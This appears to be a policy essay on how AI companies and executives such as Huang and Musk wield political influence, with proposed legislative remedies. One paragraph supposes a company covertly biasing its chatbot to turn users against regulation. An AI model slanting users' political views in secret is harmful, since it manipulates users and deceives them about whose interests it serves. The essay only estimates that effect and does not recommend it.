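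Support for controlling AI itself is broad too. An AP-NORC survey from September found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. A Pew survey found that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI (University of Georgia, *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*). That distrust helps companies that want to regulate themselves, although 59% also had little or no confidence in the companies.

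### What one executive can do that a company can't

A company's political choices have to be acceptable to its directors, lawyers and customers, but an executive can avoid these checks by using personal money or connections. For example, federal contractors may not give money to super PACs, but the people who run those contractors may. Founders who control a majority of shareholder votes are also hard to remove if their politics damage the company.

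#### Access to the president

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, is the clearest example of a company leader with direct access to President Trump. In October 2025 Trump cited a call with Huang as one reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. That December, after Huang had lobbied for months, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China.

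Lau and colleagues describe another episode, in November 2026. Huang resigned on the 12th, after reports about the relationship that senators later questioned him about, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. The board said on the 17th that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, and Huang was back in his job by the 23rd. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why Trump had intervened.

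Huang has acknowledged the relationship. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, and it has announced stricter checks on its customers. This doesn't prove that Huang could get a safety law blocked, but few companies could expect a president to overrule their board for one employee.

#### Personal spending and a media platform

Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*). He also owns the social network X, so he didn't have to buy advertising on somebody else's platform, as other rich donors do. He had more than 200 million followers there and used the site as a megaphone for Trump (The Spokesman-Review, 2024, *Elon Musk is now America’s largest political donor*).

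After the election Trump chose Musk to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal spending and staff. Thadani, Morse and Reston (2025) noted in *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows* that the job could let Musk influence decisions affecting Tesla and SpaceX. This was a conflict of interest whether or not Musk used the job to benefit his companies.

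Musk spent far more in 2026, with much less success. The Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that his donations had reached $486 million by December, and that only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 had won. At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton for a Senate seat in Texas. Paxton got just under 43% of the vote, and his opponent attacked him over the spending. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* quotes Musk as saying, "I feel pretty foolish about having spent so much money," though he added that the result might have been much worse without it.

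The two elections suggest that personal money buys access when the candidate wins and can hurt the candidate when voters dislike the donor. It would be a mistake to rely on that backlash, because Musk can afford many failed attempts. Scripps News calculated that $474 million, an earlier estimate of his spending, was about 0.05% of his wealth, the equivalent of $200 for someone with $400,000.

### Shares, weapons and China

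#### The stock market

AP reported that Trump sees AI as an engine of the American stock market and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. Many voters have retirement savings in shares, so a president has reason to worry about rules that would make AI companies less valuable. Trump helped Huang soon after Nvidia lost $1 trillion in market value, which is consistent with this worry, but he may simply have been helping a friend.

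But tougher AI politics doesn't necessarily hurt the whole market. On the day after the midterms, SpaceX fell 3.8% and Tesla 3.3% while the broader market rose. The government also took Anthropic's two best models offline in June, despite the damage to a very valuable company. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded then, but they are now, so officials considering the same order would have to expect its share price to fall visibly within minutes.

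#### Military and intelligence contracts

Governments also buy products from the companies they are supposed to regulate. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the law professor Veitch (2025) cites European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz's argument that governments are reluctant to reveal how technology companies' products work because they use them for surveillance and security, and that secrecy laws then protect the companies from public scrutiny. The NSA has such a conflict of interest, since it reportedly uses Mythos and its director decides which models the government reviews.

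The Pentagon, however, barred Anthropic from defence work during a dispute with the company, even though officials were using its models. They could do this because other companies sell similar models. The military may therefore resist a law that slows every developer much more strongly than it would resist a sanction against one.

Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is escaping law altogether, because sanctions don't deter software. This seems too pessimistic for now. A court can't punish a model, but it can fine the company that runs it or order the company to switch it off.

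#### The race with China

The argument that regulation helps China assumes that Chinese developers are close enough for a delay to matter, that the proposed law would delay American developers, and that China would not slow down as well. It also assumes that it is better for the United States to have dangerous AI first than to have safer AI slightly later. The argument is a serious objection to strict limits on the speed of AI development that bind only American companies, but a poor objection to incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which take up hardly any research time.

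The American government hasn't put the race with China ahead of everything else. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, although none had shipped. Nvidia would profit from those sales and also benefits when Americans fear falling behind, so lawmakers should treat its advice on China with caution. Congress can protect the American lead more directly by limiting chip exports.

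Voters' views on racing China depend on how the question is asked. In September, most Americans polled for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) said the US must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down and the government to restrict it. When a December 2025 poll made voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues after the midterms that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. The argument may still matter more to Trump, who could veto a bill over concerns about China, than to voters.

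### Could the companies use AI to change people's minds?

AI companies have a means of persuasion that oil or tobacco companies never had, because hundreds of millions of people talk to their products. In experiments, conversations with AI have changed some people's minds on political questions.

A company could secretly bias its chatbot against regulation. Suppose half of all voters used the chatbot and the bias lowered their support for a new law by one percentage point. Total support would fall by half a point, which would matter only in a very close referendum, and the company would risk a scandal. If support among users fell by ten points, total support would fall by five, which could decide many contests.

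Open persuasion is less risky for its funders. A super PAC could replace its canvassers with AI that holds a separate conversation with each voter, and the side with more money could afford more conversations. Campaigners for regulation could use the same tools, and might need them more because they have fewer staff. The effect may be smaller in a real campaign than in an experiment, because people also hear from the other side and can hang up.

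### What a legislature can do about it

#### Lobbying disclosure

American companies already report their lobbying every quarter. The reports list topics and total spending, but not whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause or got what it wanted, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Companies can also choose between accounting methods. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight counted $7.5 million in lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter, while their filings add up to $5.79 million.

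Congress could require one method and make companies file their position on each bill, along with any draft text they gave lawmakers. Voters would then have known about Anthropic's October bill without waiting for a leak. Disclosure wouldn't reduce the lobbying, and Congress can't simply ban it, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government.

#### Officials who take company jobs

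Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it, and former officials can sell their contacts. Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm where Trump's chief of staff and attorney general had both worked, took in $25.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $4.8 million a year earlier (O'Dwyer's, *Friends in High Places*, 2025). These figures cover all its clients, not just AI companies, but they give an idea of how much clients will pay for access.

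Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. It doesn't stop them from joining a company the agency regulates and advising its lobbyists. A temporary ban on such jobs would help, but it would also discourage AI researchers from working for the government, and agencies already struggle to hire them. Paying people during the ban would partly solve this problem. If 20 specialists left each year and the government paid each $200,000 to stay out of the industry for a year, it would cost $4 million a year.

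#### Campaign-finance law

The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress can't cap what individuals spend independently on elections, and in *Citizens United* (2010) it extended that protection to companies. A law that stopped Musk or Leading the Future from buying ads would almost certainly fail in court. Reversing those rulings would take a constitutional amendment or different justices.

Congress can do more about secrecy. Both AI networks include nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors, and the ads often don't mention AI. Gold described one that praised a Texas candidate as a "Trump conservative". Viewers couldn't tell that AI investors had paid for it or what they wanted. Requiring each ad to name its largest original donors would at least give voters a hint.

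Public funding could help candidates whom rich donors oppose. Suppose the government added six dollars to every dollar of small donations, up to $200 per donor. A $200 donation would then give a candidate $1,400, and about 5,700 such donations would match an $8 million attack. That is feasible in a famous race like Bores's but much harder for an unknown legislator. Super PACs could respond by spending more.

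#### Independent expertise

Better-informed legislators would depend less on what companies tell them. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised both parties and cost roughly $20 million a year, but stopped funding it in 1995. The two AI networks spent enough on the 2026 elections to fund the office for more than five years, without adjusting for inflation.

A new office could check a company's claim that a rule is technically impossible, or that a month's delay would let China take the lead. It would need access to the confidential reports that developers already file with regulators, and salaries high enough to attract people who understand them. Legislators could still ignore its advice, and a majority that found it inconvenient could close it, as has happened before.
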